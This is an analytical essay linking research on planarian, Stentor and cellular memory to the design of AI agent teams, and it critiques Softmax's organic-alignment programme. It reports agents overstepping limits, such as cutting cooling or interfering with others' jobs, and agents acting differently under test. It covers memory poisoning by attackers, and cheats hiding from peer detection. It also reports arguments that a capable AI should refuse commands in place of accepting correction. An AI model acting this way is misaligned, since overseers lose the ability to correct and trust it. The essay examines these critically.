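The 2019 study pooled worms before measuring gene activity, which could have hidden different solutions in different worms. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin therefore measured each worm separately in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (2026). They kept 50 worms in individual dishes of barium solution and 35 in water. After 23 days they analysed 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six intact worms from the water, and six that had regrown from tail pieces in water. The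 last group let them separate the effects of barium from those of regrowth, which the earlier study had not done.

Out of nearly 40,000 genes, 132 differed in activity between the barium worms and the intact ones. Regrowth from a tail in plain water had changed the activity of 1,853. Of the 132 genes, 42 had also changed in the tail group, leaving 90 specific to barium. They included immune genes and genes that help move ions across membranes. The immune genes may have been reacting to microbes that fed on the remains of the old heads, so some of the changes may not be part of the solution.

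The worms had mostly arrived at the same solution. Ten had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two formed a possible second group, which Kapsetaki and colleagues call suggestive because it is so small. They describe the result as two attractors rather than many individual solutions. In a separate experiment, worms that regrew alone differed consistently from worms that regrew in groups of 30 in only two gene transcripts. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that a successful response "may be intrinsically encoded rather than socially coordinated".

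A worm could have inherited a response that works against barium even if its ancestors never encountered barium. In the power grid, integral feedback returned the frequency to normal without any information about what had disturbed it. A cell that kept adjusting its channels and pumps for as long as its voltage was wrong could cope in the same way with barium, another drug or unusually salty water. The changes in ion transport and the similarity between the worms both fit this explanation.

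That similarity could be misleading, because some worms died and Kapsetaki and colleagues analysed only those that had fully regrown. Worms that tried other solutions may have been among the dead. Measuring gene activity also destroys the worm, so researchers can't follow how a single worm reaches its solution. They could instead sample many worms at successive times. Trial and error should produce varied patterns of gene activity at first, and many of these should later disappear, whereas feedback should move most worms in the same direction from the start. A more demanding test would be a stress that the usual feedback makes worse. If the worms also recovered from that, without using an existing backup mechanism, they would have found a new means in the stronger sense.

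### How far a score depends on chance

In 2025, Robert Chis-Ciure and Levin proposed a way to measure such abilities, with the barium worms as one example. They divide the effort a random search would take by the effort the organism's own search takes, and define search efficiency as the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. A score of 3 means that a random search would take a thousand times as much effort.

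The score depends heavily on what counts as a random search. Suppose a worm has to make each of 132 genes either more or less active, only one combination works, and the worm finds it in 1,000 trials. A random search could guess the whole combination afresh each time. It could also start with half the genes wrong, change one randomly chosen gene at a time, and keep the changes that help. Or perhaps only ten of the genes matter and the others just react.

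| Random search | Average number of trials | Worm's score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess all 132 genes at once | 5 × 10³⁹ | 36.7 |
| Change one gene at a time and keep what helps | 630 | −0.2 |
| Guess all at once, but only ten genes matter | 1,024 | 0.0 |

The worm behaves identically in all three rows. It does far better than blind guessing, but slightly worse than a simple rule that keeps helpful changes. That rule works only if each correct change brings some noticeable relief, which is plausible if cells can sense their own voltage. A high score against blind guessing therefore shows only that the search is not blind, which hardly anyone disputes.

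The score also doesn't show how the solution was found. A thermostat that goes straight to the right one of 1,000 heater settings scores 3 because an engineer has already solved the problem. An inherited reflex can also score highly because natural selection has already produced the solution. Levin counts thermostats as simple agents, so this isn't a flaw for him. But someone deciding how far to trust a part with a new problem needs to know whether it can search for a solution itself or is reusing an old one. A fairer baseline would be the best fixed feedback rule that biologists already have reason to think the cells contain.

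### What the advice needs from AI agents

Bennett advises imposing the weakest constraints that still produce the behaviour people want. His example is a slime mould that normally spreads in all directions but traces the shortest path when researchers put it in a maze. The researchers chose the walls and left the rest to the mould. He recommends doing the same with engineered systems by setting some limits, watching what the collective does, tightening or relaxing the limits, and repeating.

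This works for the slime mould because it responds consistently to the walls and doesn't look for someone who could move them. The advice to leave such parts alone requires only a wide basin of attraction, meaning that many starting states lead to the same outcome, and boundaries that steer the system into it. It doesn't require cells to have goals. A team of AI agents can have such a basin too. For example, a program that restarts any failed service will restore a website after many different faults, including some its designers didn't anticipate.

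Trusting agents to handle cases that no fixed rule covers requires much more. They must be able to find new methods, which AI agents often can. A coding agent whose usual tool fails may pick another or write its own. They must also choose methods that serve the collective, and biology gives little reason to expect that they will. Natural selection has shaped cells' responses over hundreds of millions of years, partly by eliminating bodies whose cells responded badly. AI agents have no such history, and a body whose cells follow inherited rules isn't evidence about what an inventive agent will do.

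More options bring more risk as well as more flexibility. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut a data centre's power bill, and each method available to the agent has a 5% chance of being both harmful and cheaper than every safe method, as switching off the backup cooling might be. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of five methods is like this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 50 methods, it is about 92%. An agent that minimises only cost will use such a method if it finds one, and a better problem-solver is more likely to find one.

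Some of the agents that Paliskara and colleagues studied did something similar when they interfered with other users' computing jobs. Their groups often scored higher, but to the detriment of people the system was supposed to serve.

Engineers can still let an agent choose its methods if they put firm limits on its effects. The data centre agent could reschedule work, move it between machines and rewrite inefficient programs, while a separate system prevents it from changing the cooling. Before giving it more freedom, engineers could block its usual methods in a test environment and see which alternatives it chooses. They should check the side effects as well as the bill. They should also start with decisions they can reverse, because an agent that recognises a test may choose differently when it runs a real building.

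## Cells that learn, and whether a collective can be trained

Limits can contain a team of AI agents without changing its habits, but training might change them. A trainer can teach a rat to press a lever without knowing which nerve cells to adjust, because the rat's body makes the adjustments. Levin and his colleagues want to influence cells in the same way. The corresponding advice for AI is to teach a collective through experience and signals instead of rewiring its parts. Levin also suggests that the parts of a collective will act as one if they can't tell their own memories from ones they received.

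*Self-Improvising Memory* uses the rat to argue that a whole can have a memory that none of its parts has. Skin cells in the paw touch the lever and cells in the gut receive the food, but no cell has both experiences. Something in the rat must connect the touch and the food and change the right cells. Computer scientists call this problem credit assignment, or working out which of many parts contributed to a success or failure.

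A rat solves it with a nervous system. On the standard theory, learning changes the strength of the connections between nerve cells, although *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) lists several objections. If the theory is right, the rat rewires itself during training even though the trainer rewires nothing, so it is a poor example of learning without rewiring. Cells outside any nervous system are a better test.

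### Three things called memory

Researchers use the word "memory" for very different things. In one undemanding sense, it means a lasting state. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* describes cellular memory as a continued response to a brief stimulus, and links it to having two stable states. A light switch has this kind of memory, and so do flatworms that keep growing two heads after the octanol has gone. Some biologists use the word for something even less demanding. The "memory functions" in *Memory functions reveal structural properties of gene regulatory networks* (Herrera-Delgado, Perez-Carrasco and colleagues, 2018) are terms in an equation that describe how part of a gene network reacts to its own past through the rest of the network.

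A trained response is a change in how a system reacts to a particular stimulus. A dog has a trained response if it salivates at a bell it used to hear before meals but not at a whistle. Tiredness doesn't count, because it weakens responses in general.

A usable record has content that can serve several purposes. A shopkeeper who writes down that a customer owes $10 can use the note to bill the customer, refuse further credit or add up what customers owe the shop. Gershman and colleagues describe a tradition in cognitive science that treats all memory this way, as stored information that later calculations can use. The shopkeeper's notebook has no goals, so holding even a usable record doesn't require having goals.

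### Four short pulses and one long one

People remember more when they spread their study over several sessions than when they cram. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the nervous system in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*. They gave human cells a gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and put the gene under the control of CREB, a protein that helps nerve cells form long-term memories. The cells break down this version of luciferase quickly, so its level shows whether the gene is still active.

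Instead of study sessions, the cells received three-minute pulses of two drugs, forskolin and TPA, which activate signalling pathways that nerve cells use in learning. Four hours after the start, four pulses of both drugs given ten minutes apart had produced about 1.4 times as much luciferase as a single pulse. After 24 hours the ratio was 2.8, because the effect of the single pulse had faded more. With TPA alone, one pulse left luciferase 29% above the level in untreated cells after 24 hours, and four pulses left it 391% above.

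To imitate cramming, Kukushkin and colleagues gave some cells one 12-minute pulse, the same total exposure as the four spaced pulses. The spaced pulses produced significantly more luciferase a day later. For TPA, gaps of ten minutes worked better than gaps of 20 or 30. Blocking CREB removed the advantage of spacing. The cells came from a neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve cells, so the researchers repeated the main comparison in a line of kidney cells and found the same effect.

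A pathway that tires and recovers could produce this result. Suppose a pulse of any length uses up everything the pathway has ready. Once the drug is gone, the pathway regains half of what is missing every 5 minutes. Each pulse adds the amount it used to the level of some product, S, and S halves every 20 minutes. If the gap between pulses is g minutes, the first pulse adds 1 and each later pulse adds

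p = 1 − 2^(−g/5).

During each gap, the existing product shrinks by a factor of

q = 2^(−g/20).

Immediately after the fourth pulse,

S = q³ + p(q² + q + 1).

Ten-minute gaps give p = 0.75 and q = 0.71, so S reaches 1 after the first pulse, then 1.46, 1.78 and 2.01.

| Stimulation | S after the last pulse |
|---|---|
| One short pulse | 1.00 |
| One long pulse | 1.00 |
| Two short pulses, 30 minutes apart | 1.34 |
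| Four short pulses, 10 minutes apart | 2.01 |
| Four short pulses, 20 minutes apart | 1.77 |
| Four short pulses, 30 minutes apart | 1.50 |

If the gene stays on only when S passes 1.4, spaced pulses switch it on but one long pulse doesn't. Ten-minute gaps work best because by then the pathway has mostly recovered and little of the product has decayed. The model also fits the finding that two pulses as far apart as the first and last of four had no lasting effect. The model's numbers are invented, but TPA does seem to saturate quickly, since its effect after four hours was about the same whether the cells received it for three minutes or the whole time. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for spaced learning, so spaced learning may need very little machinery.

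Kukushkin objects when reporters call this memory metaphorical. In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just discovered memory processes in non-brain cells*, he says "it is literally the same process with the same evolutionary roots". He has a good case about the molecules. But the experiment measured how long a gene stayed active, which is a lasting state. Kukushkin and colleagues leave open whether training also changes how the cells respond to further training.

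### Organisms with one cell

Single-celled organisms provide better evidence of trained responses. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tried to teach *Paramecium*, which eats bacteria, to approach a wire. As Gershman and colleagues recount, she repeatedly dipped the wire into the culture, coating it with bacteria every third time. When she then tested the cells with a clean wire, more of them clung to it than before the training. Cells that had been exposed only to a clean wire showed no such change. The trained cells still clung to the wire three hours after spaced training, but not three hours after massed training.

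Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the bacteria might make the cells more likely to cling to things, perhaps because of the carbon dioxide that bacteria release. That would be a lasting state, not an association with the wire. Gershman and colleagues consider some of the criticism of Gelber misplaced, but they find much of the other early work inconclusive. *Paramecium* got faster at escaping downwards from a tube, but this may not have been learning, because a study of another organism, *Stentor*, found more downward swimming even when the exit was at the top. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues reported conditioning in a different kind of cell.

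*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism about a millimetre long. It contracts when something jolts it, but stops contracting after repeated jolts, which biologists call habituation. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) tapped dishes of these cells 60 times, let them rest for one to five hours and tapped them 60 times again. They tried 12 combinations of tapping rate and rest, with 100 cells in each. With a tap every minute and an hour's rest, a typical cell's chance of contracting halved after about 11 taps in the first series and after 36% fewer taps in the second.

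*Stentor* cells evidently keep a trace that affects later learning separately from their current response to taps. One of the paper's reviewers had long suspected, reasonably, that the cells only seem to learn faster the second time because they haven't fully recovered. After an hour's rest, their initial response was only about 70% of what it had been. Ramdas and colleagues therefore compared how fast the response was falling in the two series at moments when the cells were equally likely to contract. The speeds still differed, which incomplete recovery can't explain.

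In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) stopped *Stentor* cells from making new proteins. The cells then habituated faster and remembered for longer, whereas the same treatment has the opposite effect in animals. They conclude that *Stentor* needs new proteins to forget. They think habituation works by inactivating touch receptors on the cell's surface, with the help of calcium and of enzymes related to ones in nerve cells. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) emphasises this similarity to neurons. The memory can also persist in the offspring after a cell divides.

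If the receptor model is right, a habituated *Stentor*'s memory of the taps consists of receptors that have stopped working, and the cell can't use this memory for anything except reacting less to taps.

Associative learning would be more impressive. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, Gershman and his colleagues gave *Stentor* a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After the first ten pairs, the cells contracted at the weak tap, though this response faded as the pairs continued. Strong taps might make a cell react more to any touch, so it is important to compare these cells with others that receive the same number of each tap at unrelated times. A larger response to the weak tap after pairing would be good evidence of association.

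### Simulated gene networks

Genes switch one another on and off, and a network of them can in principle learn an association by changing which genes are active, without any change in its connections. Suppose a stress signal turns on a protective gene. A harmless signal can also turn it on, but only while a helper gene is active. The helper becomes active when both signals arrive together, and then keeps itself on. At first the harmless signal does nothing by itself. After one pairing, it turns on the protective gene without the stress signal, because the helper is still active.

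*Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* models learning of this general kind, with stresses such as heat or toxic chemicals replacing the food or pain used in animal experiments. Biswas, Manicka, Hoel and Levin reported in 2021 that simulated models of real gene networks show several kinds of memory, including conditioning. To find out whether any network would do the same, *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* compared biological models with 500 random ten-gene networks, matched to the biological ones in features such as the number of connections. It concluded that the biological networks have a distinctive profile of memories.

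*Self-Improvising Memory* suggests that forming memories might make a collective more of a self. In 2025, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin tested a version of this idea by training models of gene networks to form associations. Training increased a statistical measure of how much the network's behaviour depends on the whole rather than on its separate parts. A higher score means the genes have become more tightly coordinated, but it isn't evidence that the network has goals.

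Living cells might not behave as the models do, because other genes could interfere and the helper's product could run out. A direct test would be to deliver the two signals together to real cells, wait, and then check whether the harmless signal triggers the response by itself.

### Memories without an owner

Levin's idea about shared memories extends his account of stress sharing, in which a cell can't tell a neighbour's stress from its own. A signal that binds to a receptor clearly comes from outside, but one that arrives through a gap junction has nothing to show where it came from. Levin calls this memory anonymization. If an injury sets off a burst of calcium in one cell and the calcium spreads, the neighbour ends up in the same state as if it had been injured. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls this a kind of false memory for the neighbour but a true memory for the network.

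*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* concludes from this that coupled cells can't hide information from one another, so cooperation is "massively favored". Each cell then serves a larger self, the reverse of what Levin thinks happens in cancer.

The restated claim doesn't depend on cells having selves or memories. If cells react to the calcium inside them in the same way wherever it came from, an injury to one will make its neighbours react too. This reasoning is sound within limits. *Bioelectric networks* describes the loss of identity as partial, and gap junctions open and close with voltage. A burst of calcium is also brief, so it leaves a memory only if the receiving cell has some way of staying changed.

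But cells that react the same way can all react badly. A mistaken signal spreads through gap junctions as easily as a correct one, and the tadpole tumours that exchanged dye with the rest of the body still grew.

### Training and persuading

Levin ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. We have to rebuild a clock to change what it does, but we can reset a thermostat, train a dog and persuade a person with reasons.

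To train a collective, people must change how something in it responds. The gene circuit with a helper shows that this doesn't require goals, so the advice can be restated without them. But the biological evidence for it is weaker than it first seems, because the experiments on living cells did not train a collective. Every kidney cell in the dish received the same drugs, and every *Stentor* the same taps, so each cell could have changed by itself. An animal with a nervous system is still the clearest case of a trained collective of cells.

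Persuasion needs a usable record and someone who can weigh its contents against their own goals. The experiments provide no evidence that cells can do this weighing. Tapping a dish until the *Stentor* stop contracting makes them less sensitive to touch, if Rajan and colleagues are right. It doesn't convince them that the taps are harmless. AI agents can change their plans when they read a good argument, but we know that from observing AI agents, not from the experiments on cells.

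Training AI agents by reward usually adjusts a model's weights, which is a form of rewiring, and it brings back the problem of credit assignment. Suppose one agent in a team of ten can choose a method that adds 1 point to the team's score, while each of the other nine adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The others' combined contribution then has a standard deviation of √9 = 3 points. For the method's benefit to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 72 trials with the method and 72 without. In a team of 100, it needs about 792 of each.

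Engineers can rerun a task with one agent's action changed and compare the results, which a rat's body cannot do. They need fewer repeats when the other agents' behaviour varies less between the two runs.

### Shared memory among AI agents

AI agents that share a memory store can learn as a group, and we don't need evidence from kidney cells to show this. If one agent writes down that a supplier closes on Fridays, the others can use the note to schedule a delivery, place an order early or explain a delay to a customer.

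The cellular research is more useful for thinking about learning that nobody designed. A gene circuit could learn through its state alone, and a team of agents with fixed weights and no official memory could learn through the files and settings it leaves behind. The *Stentor* experiments suggest a way to check for this. After removing a bad habit from a team, engineers could measure whether the team picks it up again faster than a team that never had it. Faster relearning would suggest that they had missed some trace of the habit.

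Agents can also store mistakes. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2025 that when an agent retrieves a past task similar to its current one, it tends to produce a similar output, so stored mistakes recur in later work and may be saved again. Performance improved when the researchers were selective about what they added to the store and what they kept. Dong and colleagues showed in the same year that an attacker without direct access to an agent's memory could plant misleading records through ordinary requests, and that these records could later affect the answers other people received.

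Agents that share beliefs can already mistake their own evidence, repeated by others, for something new, and memory anonymization would make this worse. If four agents copy a finding that favours a hypothesis by three to one, a reader who takes the five unsigned entries for independent findings will multiply them to get 3⁵, or 243 to one. Without a record of who wrote what, engineers would also find it harder to trace everything that a faulty or malicious source had contributed.

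It also wouldn't reliably make the agents act as one. For example, a supplier's agent might write "we are about to run out of cash" in a store it shares with a manufacturer's agent. If the note has no author, the manufacturer's agent may take it to be about its own company and delay its payments, including the one the supplier urgently needs. It has received a false memory, as a coupled cell does, and its reaction harms the agent that wrote the note.

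Lyons and colleagues suggest that new channels of information can turn competition into cooperation by changing what each side stands to gain. Reputation often does this among people. A trader who breaks a promise loses future partners only if they can find out who broke it. Agents with separate interests therefore have more reason to cooperate when their shared memory records who did what, provided the platform attaches the names and the agents can't alter them.

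Spaced learning suggests another protection, which is to have a store give more weight to a claim that arrives several times over a week than to one that arrives many times in a minute. Similarly, a long pulse in the toy model has no more effect than a short one. This would reduce the effect of a sudden flood of copies. An attacker could still space the messages out, so the store would also have to check whether they came from independent sources.

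## Organic alignment: agents that learn to belong to a whole

A record of who did what gives agents a reason to keep their promises, but it doesn't make them care about the group. The company Softmax wants AI agents to learn to care. Emmett Shear, who runs Softmax, calls this approach organic alignment. He co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI.

### Softmax's programme

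Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, treats all alignment between individuals as a matter of shared fundamental goals. Organic alignment occurs when individuals depend on one another and also adopt the flourishing of their group as a goal. Softmax calls multicellular life one of the best examples. Cells "learn to come together to form larger organisms" by specialising in roles that support one another. Liver cells and muscle cells have different day-to-day goals but share a deeper goal, the organism's flourishing.

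Softmax hopes to repeat this in stages. Small groups of agents would first learn to align with one another in simple simulated games. Each successful group would then act as a single, more capable agent, and these larger agents would learn to align with one another, until they could also align with people.

Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system follows rules or a person's intentions. That works until the rules or the person are wrong, which the company considers more likely the smarter the AI is. Control would therefore work best when AI is weak, which is when people need control least. Organically aligned agents would get better at aligning themselves as they got smarter.

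In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a podcast episode from late 2025, Shear adds that perfect obedience would also be dangerous. A mad king loses power when people stop listening to him, but a powerful tool would keep obeying, whereas an AI system that cared about people could refuse. He still wants engineers to get better at controlling AI systems that are tools, but he objects to relying on control once systems have general intelligence, because he expects those systems to be beings. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, the other guest, thinks that even a very general AI could remain a tool. He agrees that people discover their values over time, but finds it less clear how to build that process into an AI system.

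Shear has also said, as a self-described stereotype, that failures of organic alignment look like cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. Organic alignment is never finished, because every agent has to keep aligning itself and any step can go wrong. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day, and one decision in 10,000 turns an agent against the group. That makes ten failures a day, and if the other agents catch 99% of them, they miss one about every ten days. A hierarchy might go years without a failure at the top, but such a failure could affect every agent at once.

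### The existence proof

An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing a case of it. Softmax's case is the body, and its argument can be reconstructed like this:

1. Cells have goals of their own.
2. In a healthy body they also share a deeper goal, the body's flourishing, although no cell gives the others orders.
3. They came to share that goal by learning.
4. AI agents resemble cells in the ways that allowed the learning to succeed.

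Therefore AI agents can also learn to share the goal of a larger whole, including one that contains people.

The claim that cells have goals of their own is essential, because unless a body's cells could have pursued something else, the body doesn't show that conflicting agents can cooperate. In The Cognitive Revolution, Shear says that only something with coherent goals can be aligned, since otherwise it has no goals to align with anyone else's. By that standard, a body whose cells merely follow response rules isn't an example of alignment.

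Shear could reply that a system needs very little to have goals. Drawing on the free energy principle, he looks for the states that a system keeps returning to, and treats each loop that restores such a state as a kind of belief. Cells have many such loops, but so does a building full of thermostats. The thermostats can keep the building warm together, but we can't infer from this whether ambitious employees will cooperate.

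His own example can be restated without goals. He describes cells as constantly deciding what to do, such as whether to make more red blood cells. When oxygen runs low, cells in the kidney release a hormone that keeps the precursors of red blood cells alive. More red cells carry more oxygen, so the kidney releases less of the hormone. No cell has to work out how many red cells the body needs. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, the host, Patrick McKenzie, similarly calls talk of goals a convenient gloss on what a system does. He notes that a tree needn't be intelligent for its genome to have the "goal" of making more trees.

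Liver cells are hard to square with Softmax's view. After a meal, insulin makes them store glucose, which helps the animal. But liver cells in a dish also store glucose when researchers add insulin, although no animal benefits, and a transplanted liver does so in the recipient's body. If the cells were pursuing an organism's flourishing, it would be unclear which organism's. Both facts are easy to explain if the cells follow a rule of storing glucose in response to insulin, because natural selection could preserve that rule as long as it usually kept animals alive.

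An experiment in which the usual response stopped helping would give better evidence. Researchers could make glucose storage harmful to an animal and see whether its liver cells found another way to help, even one that harmed the cells themselves. They would also have to rule out the possibility that the new response was a backup that had already evolved.

Even if cells only follow response rules, the body shows that selection can shape trillions of parts to keep a whole alive without a central controller. That should encourage engineers who build collectives from simple programs more than those whose agents already make their own plans.

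Softmax also cites families, teams and nations, whose members clearly have their own goals. These groups are more relevant to AI agents than a body is, but they are far less reliable, because their members lie, leave and start wars. Softmax's argument needs an example whose parts are as independent as people and as dependable as liver cells, and neither bodies nor human groups provide one.

### Learning and evolution

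Softmax uses "learn" both for cells that specialise and for evolution, which it says has learned organic alignment more often than any other kind of alignment. The two processes have very different timescales. A cell in an embryo becomes a liver cell within days, in response to signals from its surroundings. Evolution took many generations to change how cells respond to such signals.

If cells learned to cooperate during an animal's life, they should cooperate badly at first and improve with practice. They might also acquire different habits if experimenters rewarded them differently. But an embryo's cells have to form a working liver on the first attempt, and they usually do. Some single cells can learn, as the *Stentor* experiments show, but learning to ignore a tap is much simpler than learning to cooperate.

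The evidence therefore favours evolution as the source of cooperation among cells. Bodies whose cells cooperated left more offspring, and evolved safeguards limited cheating. Cells adjust to their surroundings throughout life, but mostly in ways that evolution shaped.

The immune system is an intermediate case. Each of its young T cells makes a partly random receptor, and many cells whose receptors bind strongly to the body's own molecules die in the thymus, where T cells mature. This makes the T cell population safer within a single lifetime, but mainly by removing dangerous cells rather than teaching them.

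Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts an agent to earn more reward, resembles evolution because both change an agent's rules for responding through an outside process that depends on results. For AI agents, people design that process by choosing the reward and deciding which groups count as successful, so training for organic alignment starts with considerable top-down control.

One critic of Softmax pointed out that evolution cannot design from the top down. The fact that bodies evolved without a central designer therefore isn't evidence that design works worse. Evolution could also discard countless bodies in which cooperation failed. Softmax can discard failed groups in a simulation, but not so easily once people depend on them.

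### Whether greater intelligence helps

Biology would support Softmax's claim about smarter agents only if cells that are better at solving problems cheated less than other cells under the same safeguards. No experiment in the preceding sections shows this, and some familiar biology suggests the opposite. A mammal's red blood cell ejects its nucleus as it matures, so it can no longer divide and therefore can't start a tumour. Tumour cells often benefit from extra abilities, such as attracting blood vessels or hiding from the immune system.

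Softmax itself has published evidence against a simple version of the claim. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) discusses a poll about a hypothetical choice between two buttons. If more than half of the people press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. In a group of 100, nobody dies if 51 press blue or if everyone presses red, but if only 49 press blue, those 49 die.

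Agarwal compares AI models from the same families at different levels of reasoning effort. Models that answer quickly often lean towards blue. When they reason more explicitly, they choose red more often, arguing that this keeps them safe whatever the others do. Agarwal gives no figures in the text and warns that small changes in wording can change the answers.

Choosing red isn't necessarily selfish, since everyone would survive if everyone chose it. The danger is that in a mixed group, some people will press blue out of trust or to save others. Agarwal attributes the models' behaviour to their training on mathematics and programming, which rewards them for reducing a problem to its formal structure and optimising. The proposed remedy is to train agents in social environments where they have to sustain cooperation despite incentives to defect. If that is right, greater intelligence helps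 alignment only with the right kind of training, which is a weaker claim than the one in the mission statement.

Greater ability didn't consistently help in Srinivasan and colleagues' team experiments either. The most capable model had the largest safety gap on one task and the smallest on another.

Shear argues that intelligence helps an agent stay aligned once it is inside a shared attractor basin. This is plausible for an agent that already wants the group to do well, because it can notice and correct its own mistakes. But an agent outside the basin can use the same intelligence to hide its actions, so greater intelligence may strengthen whatever tendency an agent already has.

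The critic therefore asked whether the basin is stable only if attack isn't much easier than defence. Shear answered that a body needs cells that try to stay aligned and are fairly good at it, plus an immune system for when they fail. He added that endless growth is a form of cancer, so an AI that tries to become a singleton, a single agent in control of everything, is already cancerous. But calling the attacker a cancer doesn't remove its advantage, and the critic's worry was that if this advantage were too large, the defence would give people a false sense of security.

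A small model shows what the balance depends on. Let a be an agent's skill at hiding and d the group's skill at detecting, and suppose the group catches a cheat with probability d/(a + d). Cheating earns G if it succeeds and costs L if the group catches it. An agent that cares only about this payoff will cheat when

aG > dL, or a/d > L/G.

If the penalty for being caught is four times the gain from success, an agent benefits from cheating once it is more than four times as good at hiding as the group is at detecting. If both abilities improve at the same rate, the balance stays the same, but deterrence fails if one agent's ability to hide gets far enough ahead of the group's ability to detect.

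Shear's approach could have an advantage here, because any of the many peers in a group might detect a cheat. If the skills of ten equal peers added up, a cheat would need more than 40 times the skill of any one of them. But the peers have to look, which agents in the sepsis teams often failed to do.

### Belonging to the wrong whole

Other critics doubt that belonging to a whole is the right aim. In a discussion of *alignment first intelligence later* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wanted AI systems that follow a precise specification and accept correction (corrigibility), and couldn't see how training agents in simulated environments would produce them.

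A reply setting out "our view on alignment" agreed that it would not, and said this was intentional. The reply argued that any written specification of goodness is only a model of goodness and will fail in circumstances its writers didn't foresee. People's commands are imperfect too, it said, so a very powerful AI that always obeyed them would eventually do something terrible. On this view, the only safe system would be one that sees itself as part of human civilisation and chooses to care about it. The commenter answered that an AI might endorse its values on reflection and still follow a specification reliably.

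The reply is right that specifications leave gaps, but without a specification engineers have less to check. They can compare an agent's actions with written rules, even imperfect ones. It is harder to tell whether an agent really cares about people, especially if it has learned that appearing to care earns it a reward.

Another commenter objected that people also align with one another organically, and that this has produced leaders like Stalin and Mao. The commenter also feared that AI systems might align with each other and come to see people as parasites on the larger whole. There is some reason for this concern, because bodies defend a boundary. The immune system attacks a transplanted kidney even though the patient would die without the kidney, so being useful to the whole doesn't guarantee being accepted by it. Shear makes a similar point in Complex Systems when he says that after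 people used language to take over the planet, other species had better hope to be inside the thing that humans like.

An agent that readily takes on a group's goals could also take on bad ones. Shear illustrates this in The Cognitive Revolution with a parable about a pill that would turn you into a vampire who kills and tortures people but feels wonderful about it. You should refuse the pill, even though your future self would approve of taking it. He says current agents are bad at foreseeing which actions will give them goals they would now reject. An agent joining a group faces the same problem, because belonging may gradually change what it approves of.

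Agarwal takes these dangers more seriously than the mission statement does, conceding that life organised in this way has also produced cancers, slavery and factory farming, and that AI agents in groups might learn to defect and conceal their motives in an arms race. But Agarwal thinks a world with many AI agents may come anyway. Agarwal also rejects loyalty to the preferences people happen to have in 2026, comparing it to a marriage that would fail if the couple kept only to their vows as they understood them on the first day. The comparison supports letting an AI's aims change along with people's, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether a particular change is an improvement.

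### Softmax's environments up to late 2026

Shear's research plan resembles how developers build language models, which they first train on a vast range of text and then adapt to particular uses. He wants to train agents on every kind of social situation, including making teams, breaking them up and changing the rules. The agents would learn theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and engineers would then adapt them to specific tasks. Theory of mind would help agents deceive as well as cooperate, and breaking up teams would also give them practice at betrayal.

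The company's open-source project, Metta AI, explores the hypothesis that social dynamics "akin to love" are crucial to cooperation. Its agents live on a grid, where they collect diamonds, convert them to energy and spend the energy on rewards. They can share resources, raise shields, or attack others to freeze and rob them. A kinship score between each pair determines how much of one agent's reward the other shares.

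This is Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, except that a programmer sets the relatedness. If an agent loses 1 point by helping another agent gain 3, the helper comes out ahead when its share of the other's reward exceeds a third. An agent that learns to help under these rules may have learned only to increase its own reward. The experimenters could find out more by setting the share to zero after training. If the agent quickly stopped helping, it had probably been helping only for the reward. If it continued, it might care about the other agent or just be acting out of habit.

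Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a way to measure how good a teammate an agent is. It puts agents into random teams and identifies the agents whose teams do better than expected. In its first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, agents on an asteroid gather resources, manage energy and defend their colony against a swarm of machines. The agents can communicate only through movement and a few symbols, and each team receives a collective score.

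Testing agents in random teams separates an agent's effect from the luck of having good partners, but it doesn't distinguish teamwork from individual skill. Suppose two agents each add 10 points to an average team's score. One is a fast miner that would also score 10 points alone. The other would score only 3 alone, but it notices what its teammates lack and brings it to them. Subtracting each agent's solo score from the points it adds to a team gives 0 points from teamwork for the fast miner and 7 for the other agent.

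The collective score also gives the team a common goal from the start, so the game can show how well agents serve that goal but not whether agents with different goals would come to share one. Softmax plans to test this later, with agents that develop shared goals and with human participants.

The original version of the game was discontinued before it reached that stage. According to PyPI's *cogames* (2026), Softmax had retired the software by the end of May 2026 in favour of a new system, Coworld, and did not carry over the version of *Cogs vs Clips* built into it. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes the newer arrangement, in which people and their coding agents build players and enter them in leagues. The stated aim is still to study how agents learn when and how to share goals.

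One of the new environments, Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, is based on the board game *Diplomacy*. Seven language-model players control the great powers of Europe in 1901. Before each round of moves, a player can send one public message and up to six private letters. It can also attach pledges that a program can check, such as a promise to stay out of a province. Players can break their pledges, but the game records each broken pledge as a "stab".

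By October 2026 the league had reached round 475, and its seven ranked entries had ratings from 850 to 1,158. These ratings show which entries win but don't show whether the winners keep their pledges. Softmax could learn more from the pledges, for example by comparing how often strong and weak players break them.

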